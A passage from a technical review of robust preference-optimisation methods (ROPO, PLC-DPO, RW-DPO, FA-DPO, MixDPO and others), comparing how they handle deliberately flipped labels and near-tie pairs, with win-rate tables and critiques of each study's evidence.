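The setting γ = 1, which reproduced an honest 60-to-40 split in the earlier calculation, scored lowest. This is not very surprising, because the classifier always picks the same winner for a pair, so all the clean labels on it agree, and the pairs with nearly equal scores were removed. With 40% of labels flipped, a group of 100 similar pairs has 60 labels for the better answer and 40 against it, and the model should still become certain which answer is better. Honest annotators can produce the same split on a close pair, where certainty would be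 wrong. The film-review test contained no near-ties, so it could not show the harm of becoming certain about them.

Fujisawa and colleagues ran a dialogue test on Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which GPT-4 rewrote weak answers. They flipped up to 40% of 42,500 training labels and trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the test set. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with both models, and with Phi-2 it was the only loss to exceed 50%. It also flagged the flipped labels almost perfectly.

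But Golden HH is unusually easy. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO on unaltered data. It ranked 98.9% of held-out pairs correctly on Golden HH and 68.2% on UltraFeedback. The winners and losers in Golden HH come from different sources, so a model can often recognise the winner by its style, and a flipped label stands out.

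The third test used larger models and OASST1, a set of 18,000 conversation messages in 35 languages, with 40% of labels flipped. For Ministral-8B, the win rate was 0.63 with Hölder-DPO, 0.61 with Dr. DPO, 0.58 with DPO and 0.57 with rDPO. The order was the same for NeMo-12B, with 0.65 for Hölder-DPO and 0.60 for DPO. The comparison does not include training on unflipped labels, so it can't show how much of the damage from the flipped labels each loss prevented.

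### ROPO filters pairs and replaces them

*ROPO* combines a robust loss with the removal of suspect pairs. The loss adds a term to DPO that gives less weight to strongly contradicted labels. Between rounds of training, the method drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. The model then writes new answers to the dropped prompts, and the method pairs these with the original answers, always marking the original as the winner. The researchers added this step because a filter can discard an important prompt along with a bad label, such as a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination whose answers someone ranked wrongly.

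GPT-4 judged the results against fixed opponents:

| Training data and model | Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| | ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| Reddit summaries, Mistral-7B | DPO | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| | ROPO | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Reddit summaries, Llama-2-7B | DPO | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |
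| | ROPO | 78.8% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

More training widened the gap between DPO and ROPO. With 20% of the summary labels flipped, Mistral-7B's win rate after one pass through the data was 56.8% with DPO and 68.8% with ROPO. After three passes, it was 48.6% with DPO and 77.8% with ROPO, which fits the idea that DPO gradually memorises wrong labels.

*ROPO*'s breakdown for UltraFeedback suggests that the new loss helped more than the filter, although the paper describes the filter as the most effective part of its method. At 40% flips, the new loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, adding the filter brought it to 88.1%, and adding the new answers lowered it slightly. Without planted flips, the loss and the filter together reached 89.4%, below DPO's 90.6%, and only the new answers lifted the result to 91.1%. These differences are small, and the DPO figure comes from an earlier published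 model, but they suggest that discounting pairs slightly lowered the win rate on the original labels and that the new answers made up for it.

The filter identified flipped labels better than chance, but it made many mistakes. In a test on the summaries with Llama-2-7B, among the 20% of pairs with the highest ROPO loss, 60% had deliberately flipped labels, compared with about 34% when pairs were ranked by DPO loss. So 40% of the pairs the filter would remove had their original label.

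### PLC-DPO sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied

Most robust losses treat a doubtful label as either right or wrong. PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, adds a third possibility. It takes the margin m of each pair, subtracts a running average of all margins and divides by their running standard deviation, which gives a standardised margin z. In the default version, three scores follow from it, each with a constant added: z/0.55 for "clean", −z/0.55 for "flipped" and −|z|/1.15 for "tied". The method converts the scores into three weights that add up to one and uses them to mix three losses:

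- clean: −log σ(m), which is ordinary DPO
- flipped: −log σ(−m), which is DPO with the label reversed
- tied: log(1 + exp(|m|)), which is lowest at a margin of zero

The third loss, the tied loss, equals the flipped loss when the margin is positive and the clean loss when it is negative, because −log σ(−m) equals log(1 + exp(m)). In both cases it pushes the margin back towards zero. Finally, the method blends this mixture of losses with ordinary DPO. The mixture's share grows with the largest of the three weights, up to 85%.

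Subtracting the average margin can give a near-tie a high flipped weight even when the model agrees with its label. Suppose margins average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the model has correctly learned a margin of 0.2 on a near-tie. That pair has a z of −1.8, so if the three constants are equal, its flipped weight is 0.99. RW-DPO, the method of reliability weights, avoids this problem because it does not subtract the average.

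A test with artificial ties supports the same conclusion. Cho and colleagues took pairs with equal UltraFeedback scores, chose the "winner" at random, and ran them through a model trained on unaltered data. The model gave these pairs an average flipped weight of 0.19 and a tied weight of only 0.09, compared with 0.13 and 0.08 for ordinary pairs. A high flipped weight does little harm for exact ties, because the random labels favour either answer equally often. For a pair with a slight but real preference, it would weaken or reverse the label's effect on training.

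PLC-DPO nevertheless did well when the researchers replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with such ties. Its win rate against a model trained by DPO on the same data rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30% of the pairs replaced. RE-PO, which can only trust or reverse a label, won 51.6% of its comparisons with DPO at that level.

The results on human disagreement are weaker. On the pairs with human votes mentioned earlier, the tied weight averaged only 0.10 even where most annotators called a tie, so the other 0.90 went to the two losses that favour one answer.

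### Where PLC-DPO wins and loses

The main result for PLC-DPO is a mean win rate of 60.5% against DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next best method. The mean covers 57 combinations of training data, base model and benchmark, none of which involved deliberately flipped labels.

| Training data | Comparisons | PLC-DPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7% | ROPO, 59.6% |
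| Golden HH | 15 | 74.3% | rDPO, 78.9% |
| Nectar | 14 | 50.6% | RE-PO, 49.9% |
| ORPO-mix | 7 | 50.2% | Dr. DPO, 49.2% |
| All | 57 | 60.5% | rDPO, 55.5% |

The five-point lead in the last row overstates PLC-DPO's advantage. On UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO is about one point ahead of ROPO, and on Nectar and ORPO-mix it barely differs from ordinary DPO. On Golden HH, rDPO did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons. Cho and colleagues cite a length-penalising version of DPO for rDPO, so their rDPO may not be the loss by Chowdhury and colleagues.

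PLC-DPO lost to DPO in eight of the 57 comparisons, all eight with Qwen2.5-7B trained on Nectar or ORPO-mix. The worst result was 41.2% on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 prompts. In separate runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO also lost on MT-Bench (42.5%) and on prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data (45.8%).

The same experiments show how much discounting can hurt performance when it isn't needed. On unaltered Nectar data, ROPO's win rate against DPO across three benchmarks was only 25.9%. With 30% of the labels flipped, it was 69.3%. PLC-DPO's win rate rose from 50.0% to 72.3%. In each case DPO was trained on the same labels, so much of the rise reflects damage to DPO. PLC-DPO looks like the safer choice of the two for a developer who doesn't know how many of the labels are wrong.

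Cho and colleagues also flipped labels in UltraFeedback and measured each trained model's win rate against a DPO model trained on the original labels. They report exact figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Vicuna benchmark, where PLC-DPO won 66.9%, 65.6%, 71.3% and 61.9% at flip rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, ahead of ROPO at every rate. Dr. DPO fell from 51.3% to 33.8%. The extra flips are unlikely to have caused PLC-DPO's rise between 10% and 20%, because with 80 questions in the benchmark, the standard error of each win rate is about five points.

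### Similar win rates from very different corrections

Luo and colleagues reused this benchmark to compare PLC-DPO with their own RW-DPO. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model for two passes on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, repeated every run with three random seeds, and used a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels as the opponent.

| Loss | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
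|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative DPO and rDPO performed worse as the flip rate rose, even though they received the true rate. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did not get worse, and both beat DPO trained on correct labels even when 30% of their own labels were flipped.

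Luo and colleagues tested whether each method had found the wrong labels by measuring how much weight it shifts to the reversed label, and on which pairs. In RW-DPO, 26%, 43% and 51% of the total shift fell on flipped pairs at the three flip rates. In PLC-DPO, the shares were 10%, 20% and 30%, exactly what random corrections would give. The two methods nevertheless had almost identical win rates, so win rates alone don't show whether a method found the wrong labels.

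Cho and colleagues obtained a better result for their own method. With 20% of labels flipped, the average flipped weight was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others. Timing may explain part of the difference. Luo and colleagues calculated the weights from the final model after two passes, when it may have memorised many flips, while Cho and colleagues accumulated them over a single pass. It remains unclear why corrections that look random at the end of training accompany such a good win rate. Keeping margins small cannot be the whole explanation, because conservative DPO also keeps them small and came last.

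On the language model, RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, and at most half of the pairs it flagged were actually flipped. It did much better in simulations with a correctly specified linear model, where the researchers flipped only pairs with a gap of at least 3.5. There it found 95% of the flips, and 91% of its flags were right. An ordinary regression that discards suspicious pairs did about as well, with 94% and 95% on the same two measures. Simple removal may therefore be enough for flips on very clear pairs.

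The simulations also measured the effect of correcting for flipped labels when there were none. The relative error of the estimates was 0.16 for DPO, 0.18 for RW-DPO, 0.31 for Copas's model and 0.45 for rDPO.

### Flips that are likelier on some pairs than others

Random flipping gives every pair the same chance of a wrong label, but real mistakes may depend on how close the answers are. This matters because flipping changes the split of labels more on clear pairs. If one label in five is flipped, a split of 95 to 5 becomes 77 to 23, while a split of 55 to 45 only becomes 53 to 47.

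Chittepu and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise. Since their labels compare the strength of two preferences, a flip here reverses a judgment about strength. When they flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of these labels at random, the win rates of both versions of their method fell. They then made flips likelier where the two preferences were similar in strength, keeping each correct label with probability

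σ(difference in strength / τ),

where a higher τ means more noise. As τ rose from 1 to 16, the win rate of the version with random matching went from 56% to 59%, and that of the version with equal representation stayed at 56%. Accuracy rose slightly in both.

The researchers conclude that their method is robust to noise on close comparisons and suggest that such flips may even prevent overfitting, but the evidence is less clear. At τ = 1, pairs that differ by 2 points are flipped 12% of the time, and pairs that differ by 8 are almost never flipped. At τ = 16, the rates are 47% and 38%, so the noise affects clear cases almost as much as close ones. It is hard to see why this should be harmless when 50% random flips are not. The comparison also lacks a noise-free run. In the main experiment, the version with random matching won 62% without noise. If the two set-ups match, flips at the lowest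 setting had already lowered the win rate by six percentage points.

Cho and colleagues flipped the labels on some of the pairs they call hard and found that PLC-DPO had trouble recognising the flips. At a flip rate of 5%, the flipped pairs had an average flipped weight of 0.07, compared with 0.28 for the rest. When a flipped pair was compared with a randomly chosen unflipped one, it had the higher flipped weight only 29% of the time. This rose to 49% at a flip rate of 20% and 59% at 30%. The model may have favoured the opposite label on many of these pairs to begin with, in which case flipping them would have made them look correct.

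Flips that follow a visible feature of the answers, such as their length, are harder to correct, as the theory behind RW-DPO suggested. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, DPO had an error of 0.38 in the direction of the estimated preference when labels were flipped at random, and RW-DPO did no better. When the flips depended on a feature, the error was 0.59 for DPO and 0.57 for RW-DPO, compared with 0.15 for a fit to the correct labels.

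Xu and colleagues designed FA-DPO for this kind of noise. It uses the same formula as Copas's model but gives each pair its own flip probability. A small logistic regression estimates that probability from the lengths of the answers, how well the language model predicts their wording, and the size of the margin. Training alternates between the regression and the language model.

To test it, the researchers first removed every UltraFeedback pair whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which cut the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400 and removed most of the likely near-ties. They then created another logistic model of the same kind and flipped the pairs to which it assigned a probability of at least 0.8.

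| Data and loss | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% | 67.0% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | 73.1% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 69.8% |
| Golden HH, DPO | 98.9% | 58.6% | 87.0% | 26.9% |
| Golden HH, FA-DPO | 99.6% | 98.8% | 88.7% | 78.6% |

These results are for the one-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly, and win rate is measured against the model before preference training. On Golden HH, flipping 10% of the labels in this patterned way cut DPO's win rate from 87% to 34%. FA-DPO also did better than the other losses on two larger models.

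The test favours FA-DPO. In the runs with planted flips, its regression had the right kind of formula and one of the features behind the flips, length, although the researchers withheld the others. Nobody knows which formula or features would be right for real annotators. The method also assumes that annotators first form a true preference and that something external, such as distraction or tampering, then reverses it. If some annotators prefer short answers to certain questions, the regression could treat their preference as a pattern of errors.

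Near-ties raise another difficulty. FA-DPO gives a pair no weight when its estimated flip probability is 0.5, which Xu and colleagues describe as a useful way to filter out ambiguous pairs. A pair with a 50% chance of a flip produces the same labels as a pair with a gap of zero. The flipped pair's labels contain no information, but the zero-gap pair's labels show that people find the answers equally good, and FA-DPO would discard that information.

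In the UltraFeedback rows, DPO trained with 40% of labels flipped ranked held-out pairs barely better than chance, yet its win rate was only 2.6 points lower than without flips. A model can apparently still write better answers overall after losing most of its ability to tell which of two given answers people prefer, so win rate alone can fail to reveal that loss.

### From planted flips to real labels

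When researchers reverse labels at random, DPO usually gets worse, while several losses that discount contradicted labels keep most of their quality. Different research groups have found this on several datasets, with models of one to twelve billion parameters. These results are good evidence for one kind of robustness, namely to random flips, and the evidence is strongest for pairs with a clear winner.

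These experiments do not establish that the real labels the methods discount are wrong. To score a detector, researchers have to treat every label they did not flip as correct, so a flagged original label counts as a false alarm even if the annotator made a mistake. The recorded accuracy may therefore be too low, but researchers cannot tell from the experiment which false alarms were annotators' mistakes.

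Better results on unaltered data do not settle the question either. *ROPO* reports that its method beat DPO by 16 points on the Reddit summaries without any planted flips, and it interprets such gains as a sign that the dataset contains a lot of noise. But the method also generated new answers, and it kept improving over extra passes that often made DPO worse. PLC-DPO is another reason for caution, because it beat DPO in Luo and colleagues' test even though its final corrections fell on flipped and unflipped pairs alike.

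Cho and colleagues came closest to testing natural errors. On 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, they compared the flipped weight with the rankings of a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which contradicted 22.9% of the labels. A randomly chosen pair with a contradicted label had a higher flipped weight than a randomly chosen pair without one 78% of the time, so PLC-DPO does not assign these weights arbitrarily. However, the same reward model also determined the main win rates, so a method that moves labels towards its rankings will score well whether or not people agree with those rankings.

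PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO was smaller with a different judge. For the seven-billion-parameter model, with the reward model as judge, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO was 61.4% on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 76.9% on Vicuna. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, as judge, it was 56.8% on a sample of AlpacaEval 2 and 61.3% on Vicuna. Neither judge can establish what the original annotators would have chosen on careful reflection. People would have to judge the discounted pairs again to find that out.

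## Experiments and training recipes that drop close pairs

Researchers can test whether the close pairs in a real dataset help or harm a model by ranking all the dataset's pairs, training on one part of the ranking at a time and comparing the results. Deliberately flipping labels cannot show this. Studies that train on ranked pairs disagree, largely because they rank the pairs by different measures, and a pair at the bottom of one ranking can be near the top of another.

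### A vote of ten reward models

Wang and colleagues at Fudan University ran an early experiment of this kind, published in January 2024. They used the ten reward models whose average scores they had checked against GPT-4. All ten had trained on the same pairs, in different orders, from Anthropic's dialogue dataset HH-RLHF. For about a quarter of the pairs, the labelled loser had the higher average score, even though the models had trained on those labels. The researchers then ranked the pairs by the labelled winner's average score minus the loser's, split the ranking into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone.

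The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on held-out pairs. Those trained on the next two tenths learned almost nothing, with an accuracy of about 50%. The other six tenths produced much better models, but the highest tenth did not produce the best one. On that tenth, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned surface patterns. Smoothing the labels improved that model considerably.

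In one of their examples of ranked pairs, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, the other asks what kind of program the user wants, and the average difference in score is 0.003. In another example, a user asks for a singer's home address, and a refusal scores 9.16 above an answer that supplies one.

Wang and colleagues call the lowest-ranked fifth of pairs "incorrect". When they reversed the labels, these pairs became useful training data, which they take as further confirmation that the original labels were noisy. But the ranking is circular because the ten models were trained on the labels they then scored. A low average means only that a label goes against the pattern in the rest of the data.

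Suppose a dataset contains no mistakes and every pair has a gap of 1. Annotators will then honestly prefer the slightly worse answer in 27% of the labels. Models that have learned the true preference rank all of those labels lowest. A new model trained on the lowest fifth gets only labels for the worse answer, learns the preference backwards and agrees with 27% of held-out labels. Reversing the labels raises that to 73%. So training on the lowest-ranked labels would do harm, and reversing them would help, even though none of them are mistakes.

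Some of the lowest-ranked labels are probably wrong. One pair had an average gap of −5.86. If that were the true gap, only 0.3% of honest labels would favour the worse answer. GPT-4's judgements, which were not used in the ranking, also contradicted most of the lowest-ranked labels in the held-out data. This is independent evidence about which answer is better, but it does not distinguish a slip from an honest vote for the slightly worse answer. The circularity can also hide systematic mistakes, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer.

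Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on the whole dataset, with and without correcting the suspect labels. The uncorrected models reached the highest accuracy on the original held-out labels, though it later declined. Their accuracy fluctuated on held-out labels from GPT-4, while the corrected models were steadier. The researchers conclude that the uncorrected models had overfitted to noise, but the same result would appear if the correction had erased annotators' preferences that GPT-4 did not share.

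The corrected reward models made reinforcement learning more stable. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on ordinary requests.

### Removing the hardest half

One way to avoid the circularity is to judge each label with a model that was not trained on it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO and used it to compute the DPO loss of every pair in the other half. They repeated this three times and averaged the losses. Their method, Selective DPO, discards the pairs with the highest average loss, which they call difficult, and trains on the rest from easy to hard. Nearly all of the benefit came from discarding the difficult pairs rather than from ordering the rest.

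On UltraFeedback, the researchers kept the easier half of the pairs. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Compared with ordinary DPO, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the one-half cut-off after seeing results on the same 805 prompts, scored by a different judge.

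The "difficult" pairs here are those with the highest DPO loss, not the closest pairs. The loss is 0.69 when the margin is zero and higher when the margin is negative, so the highest losses come from pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels. A filter that discards the most difficult half of the data removes those pairs first and then, if they make up less than half, the near-ties.

Gao and colleagues argue that most of the difficult pairs are not mislabelled. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of a 7,000-pair dataset, performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. Most of the labels are therefore unlikely to be wrong, but they could be a mixture of right and wrong. If half are wrong, reversing all of them leaves just as many wrong labels, and reversing the label on a near-tie changes very little. Reversal did help in the Fudan experiment, but there it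 was applied to the lowest fifth of pairs, a smaller and more extreme group.

Their explanation is that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. As evidence, they report that the best share of the data to train on grew from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Capacity may well explain the difficulty of pairs that require expert knowledge or careful reasoning, but it cannot explain why a true near-tie is hard, since people cannot tell those answers apart either.

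Deng and colleagues looked at near-ties and contradicted labels separately, which makes their experiment more informative about close pairs. They ranked pairs in two ways, by the rating gap under a strong reward model and by the margin of a small model trained on 2,000 random pairs. From each ranking they took the 2,000 highest pairs, the 2,000 closest to zero and the 2,000 lowest, where the reward model or the small model most strongly favoured the labelled loser. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO, and GPT-4 judged its answers:

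| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Highest rating gap | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Rating gap near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Lowest rating gap | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Highest margin | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Margin near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Lowest margin | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
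| Both measures high | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on pairs that scored near zero gave win rates 3 to 10 points below those from random pairs, though on the summaries it did better than training on the full dataset. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs, whose labels another model contradicted, lowered win rates by 14 to 57 points. Most of the damage therefore came from the contradicted labels, which a developer could remove while keeping the near-ties.

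The training curves are also evidence against the idea that difficult pairs are too hard to learn. The loss on the lowest pairs fell about as fast as the loss on the highest, so the model readily learned incorrect labels. The loss stayed high only on the near-zero pairs, as one would expect if neither answer is clearly better.

Deng and colleagues' own method combines the two measures and keeps only pairs that score well on both. Llama-3-8B trained on the tenth of UltraFeedback selected this way reached a length-adjusted win rate of 19.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.3% for the full dataset and 12.3% for a random tenth. They explain the gain by showing that noise shrinks the estimated reward, while selecting pairs with wide margins inflates it. Keeping only unanimous votes causes the same inflation, which may not offset the shrinkage by the right amount.

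A related method, RAPPO, builds the filter into the loss. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, argue that ambiguous pairs can dominate the training signal when the reference model is poorly aligned with human preferences. They prove a better guarantee on DPO's performance on new data when it leaves out the hardest pairs. On a safety dataset, their model's helpfulness score was 34.8% higher than DPO's. Its harmlessness score was 21% lower, which is an improvement only if that score measures harm.

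### Close pairs under supervised fine-tuning

All of these results come from training with a preference loss. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether close pairs are useless or whether DPO handles them badly. They measured closeness by the gap between language models' ratings in UltraFeedback, where about half of the pairs differ by less than one point.

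When Llama-3-8B was trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three rating-gap bands, the results got worse as the gap narrowed. Training on 2,000 pairs with identical ratings left the model slightly below its starting point on AlpacaEval 2.

Their method, MixDPO, first trains with DPO on the clearer pairs, in order from the widest rating gap to the narrowest. It then switches to supervised fine-tuning for the 7,387 pairs with a rating gap below 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the winning answer and ignores the losing one. Arena-Hard, in the last column, is a benchmark of demanding user prompts.

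| Training of Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |
| MixDPO, threshold 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% | – |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% | – |

The most useful evidence comes from three runs that shared the same DPO stage on the clearer pairs. One then continued with DPO on the close pairs, one switched to supervised fine-tuning on them, and one stopped. Switching clearly raised the length-adjusted win rate over stopping, with little loss in the raw win rate. The choice of pairs also seems to matter. In a test that used supervised fine-tuning on the next-closest tenth of the data and DPO on the closest tenth, the length-adjusted win rate fell to 8.7%, below ordinary DPO.

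The benefit depends on the setup, though. MixDPO did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-8B, and the two were nearly level with Mistral-7B, at 10.2% and 10.0%. Raising the threshold to 1.5, which moved about half the dataset to supervised fine-tuning, left the model's raw win rate below its starting point. When the researchers measured closeness by a reward model's scores or by the distance between the two texts' embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning) instead of the original ratings, the length-adjusted win rate was below DPO's.

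It is also unclear what the model learned from the close pairs. Pang and colleagues credit the supervised stage with countering a drift towards overly long answers, which would help on a length-adjusted measure whatever the pairs contained. That stage trains only on the winning answer from each close pair, so MixDPO discards the comparison. If two answers are about equally good, training on the losing ones might work just as well, and a run that did so would show whether the annotators' choices mattered.

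The same study casts doubt on Selective DPO. Pang and colleagues found that it scored slightly below ordinary DPO on the length-adjusted measure for both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, although it did better with Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already put through preference training, it scored only 3.3%, while DPO reached 19.5% and MixDPO about 29%. A competing team ran these tests, so the failure may reflect the settings rather than the method. But Gao and colleagues developed Selective DPO on models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, so their results do not show that it works on models that have already had preference training.

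### Likelihood displacement

Close pairs can cause trouble under DPO even when their labels are correct. The loss depends only on the margin, which can grow while the probability of both answers falls, as long as the loser's falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a drop in the winner's probability "likelihood displacement". Since the probabilities of all answers add up to one, some other answer must then become more likely.

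They produced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

This happens because a language model scores each word by multiplying the word's vector by the model's current internal state. To widen the margin between two words, training moves that state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the other's. The subtraction cancels out whatever the two vectors have in common.

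A simplified example has a single dimension, the degree of agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. The winner minus the loser is −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5, so training moves the state towards agreement. Each word's score changes by 0.5 times its own position:

| Word | Position | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | +0.50 |
| No | −1 | −0.50 |
| Never | −1.5 | −0.75 |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the label required, but "Yes" has gained on both.

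For longer answers, Razin and colleagues show that the winner's probability tends to fall more when the model represents the two answers in similar ways. They measure this with the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let H₊ be the sum of the model's internal states over the words of the winner and H₋ the same sum for the loser. Then

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊,

and a higher value means that the answers are more alike to the model.

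The effect can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this drop more effectively than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

The loss causes this effect, which can occur even when the label is correct. In ordinary DPO with β = 0.1, a margin of 2 also requires the ratio between the winner's and the loser's probability to grow by a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million. If two answers share most of their words, nearly all of that change has to come from the few places where they differ. A reward model trained on the same pair avoids the problem, since it scores answers without changing how likely a language model is to write them. A loss that can represent ties also avoids it, at least for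 pairs marked as ties.

Answers that the model treats as similar can also differ widely in quality. Two answers to a medical question may differ by a single word that makes one of them dangerous. A filter based on similarity could remove that pair along with the harmless near-ties.

It is less clear how much displacement matters for ordinary chat. Pang and colleagues suggest that it explains why close pairs do badly under DPO, but their comparison offers little support. Removing the 10% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest CHES scores lowered Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate from 9.4% to 8.1%, and removing half lowered it to 6.2%. Three changes to the loss, all designed to prevent displacement, gave win rates between 4.3% and 4.6%. Either displacement does little harm in such data or these remedies do more harm than the displacement they prevent.

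### Why some studies favour small gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend almost the opposite of Selective DPO. They compute a DPO-trained model's margin on every pair and keep the tenth with the lowest margins, because DPO gives these pairs the most weight. They then use each selected tenth to train a different language model with DPO. On all four datasets, the selected tenth beat a random tenth, and it matched or beat the full dataset on the length-adjusted measure.

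They also trained reward models on the selected pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better answer:

| Dataset | Lowest-margin tenth | Random tenth | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (Reddit votes) | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

The argument from pair weights assumes that the labels are correct. Qi and colleagues call negative margins undesirable and exclude them from their theory, yet they rank the pairs with the most negative margins first. The selected tenth therefore includes near-ties only if fewer than a tenth of all pairs have negative margins. Otherwise, it consists entirely of pairs that the selecting model scores in the opposite order to their labels.

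In Deng and colleagues' experiment on UltraFeedback, training on the pairs with the lowest margins gave a win rate of 37%, compared with 83% for random pairs. Qi and colleagues found the lowest-margin pairs slightly better than random on a version of the same dataset. The conflict most likely comes from the models used to compute the margins. Deng and colleagues used a small model that had learned from a sample of the same labels, so a very negative margin marked a label at odds with the rest of the dataset. Qi and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter model that had been through its own preference training. Its negative margins may often mark preferences that it had failed to learn, and those labels would be useful for training another model. No study has yet tested this explanation by running both selectors on the same pairs with the same training settings.

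Huang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the studies. Some earlier work had found that pairs with wide rating gaps train best, and other work had found the same for pairs on which the model's own margin is small. These findings are compatible, because a pair can have both properties. Huang and colleagues therefore rank pairs by

|rating gap| − |model's own margin|,

where the rating gap comes from a reward model. The pairs at the top are those on which one answer is clearly better according to the reward model while the model in training is still undecided. They are close calls for the model but not for the judge.

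Using absolute values protects against some flipped labels. On the question about Zulu soldiers, subtracting the signed values gives 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so the flipped label would look like one of the most valuable in the dataset. Subtracting the absolute values gives 0.7, below the average of 1.3. The same rule would also skip a correct label that the model confidently gets wrong.

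Huang and colleagues trained two models on the top 40% of pairs under each measure. Training on the pairs with the widest rating gaps or the smallest margins beat training on a random 40%, and the combined measure did best. Compared with random selection, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other.

When a prompt has several rejected answers, "hard" can also describe the one with the highest score. *HPS* (2025) describes a loss that concentrates on this answer because a model is most likely to confuse it with the preferred one. This helps the model learn fine distinctions if the ranking is right, but on a near-tie the loss would focus most on separating two answers that people find equally good.

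| Study | What it ranks pairs by | Pairs it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Loss of a model trained on the other half of the data | Margin clearly positive |
| Deng and colleagues | Rating gap, and margin of a small model trained on the same data | Both clearly positive |
| Pang and colleagues | Gap between the original machine ratings | Wide gaps with DPO, narrow gaps with supervised fine-tuning |
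| Qi and colleagues | Margin of a separately trained model | Lowest margins, including negative ones |
| Huang and colleagues | Rating gap minus the size of the model's own margin | Wide rating gap, small margin |

These studies used a model to measure closeness, and none ranked pairs by how evenly people divide over them. They show which pairs raise a benchmark score under that measure, so the findings do not carry over directly to pairs that humans barely distinguish.

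### What developers do with close pairs

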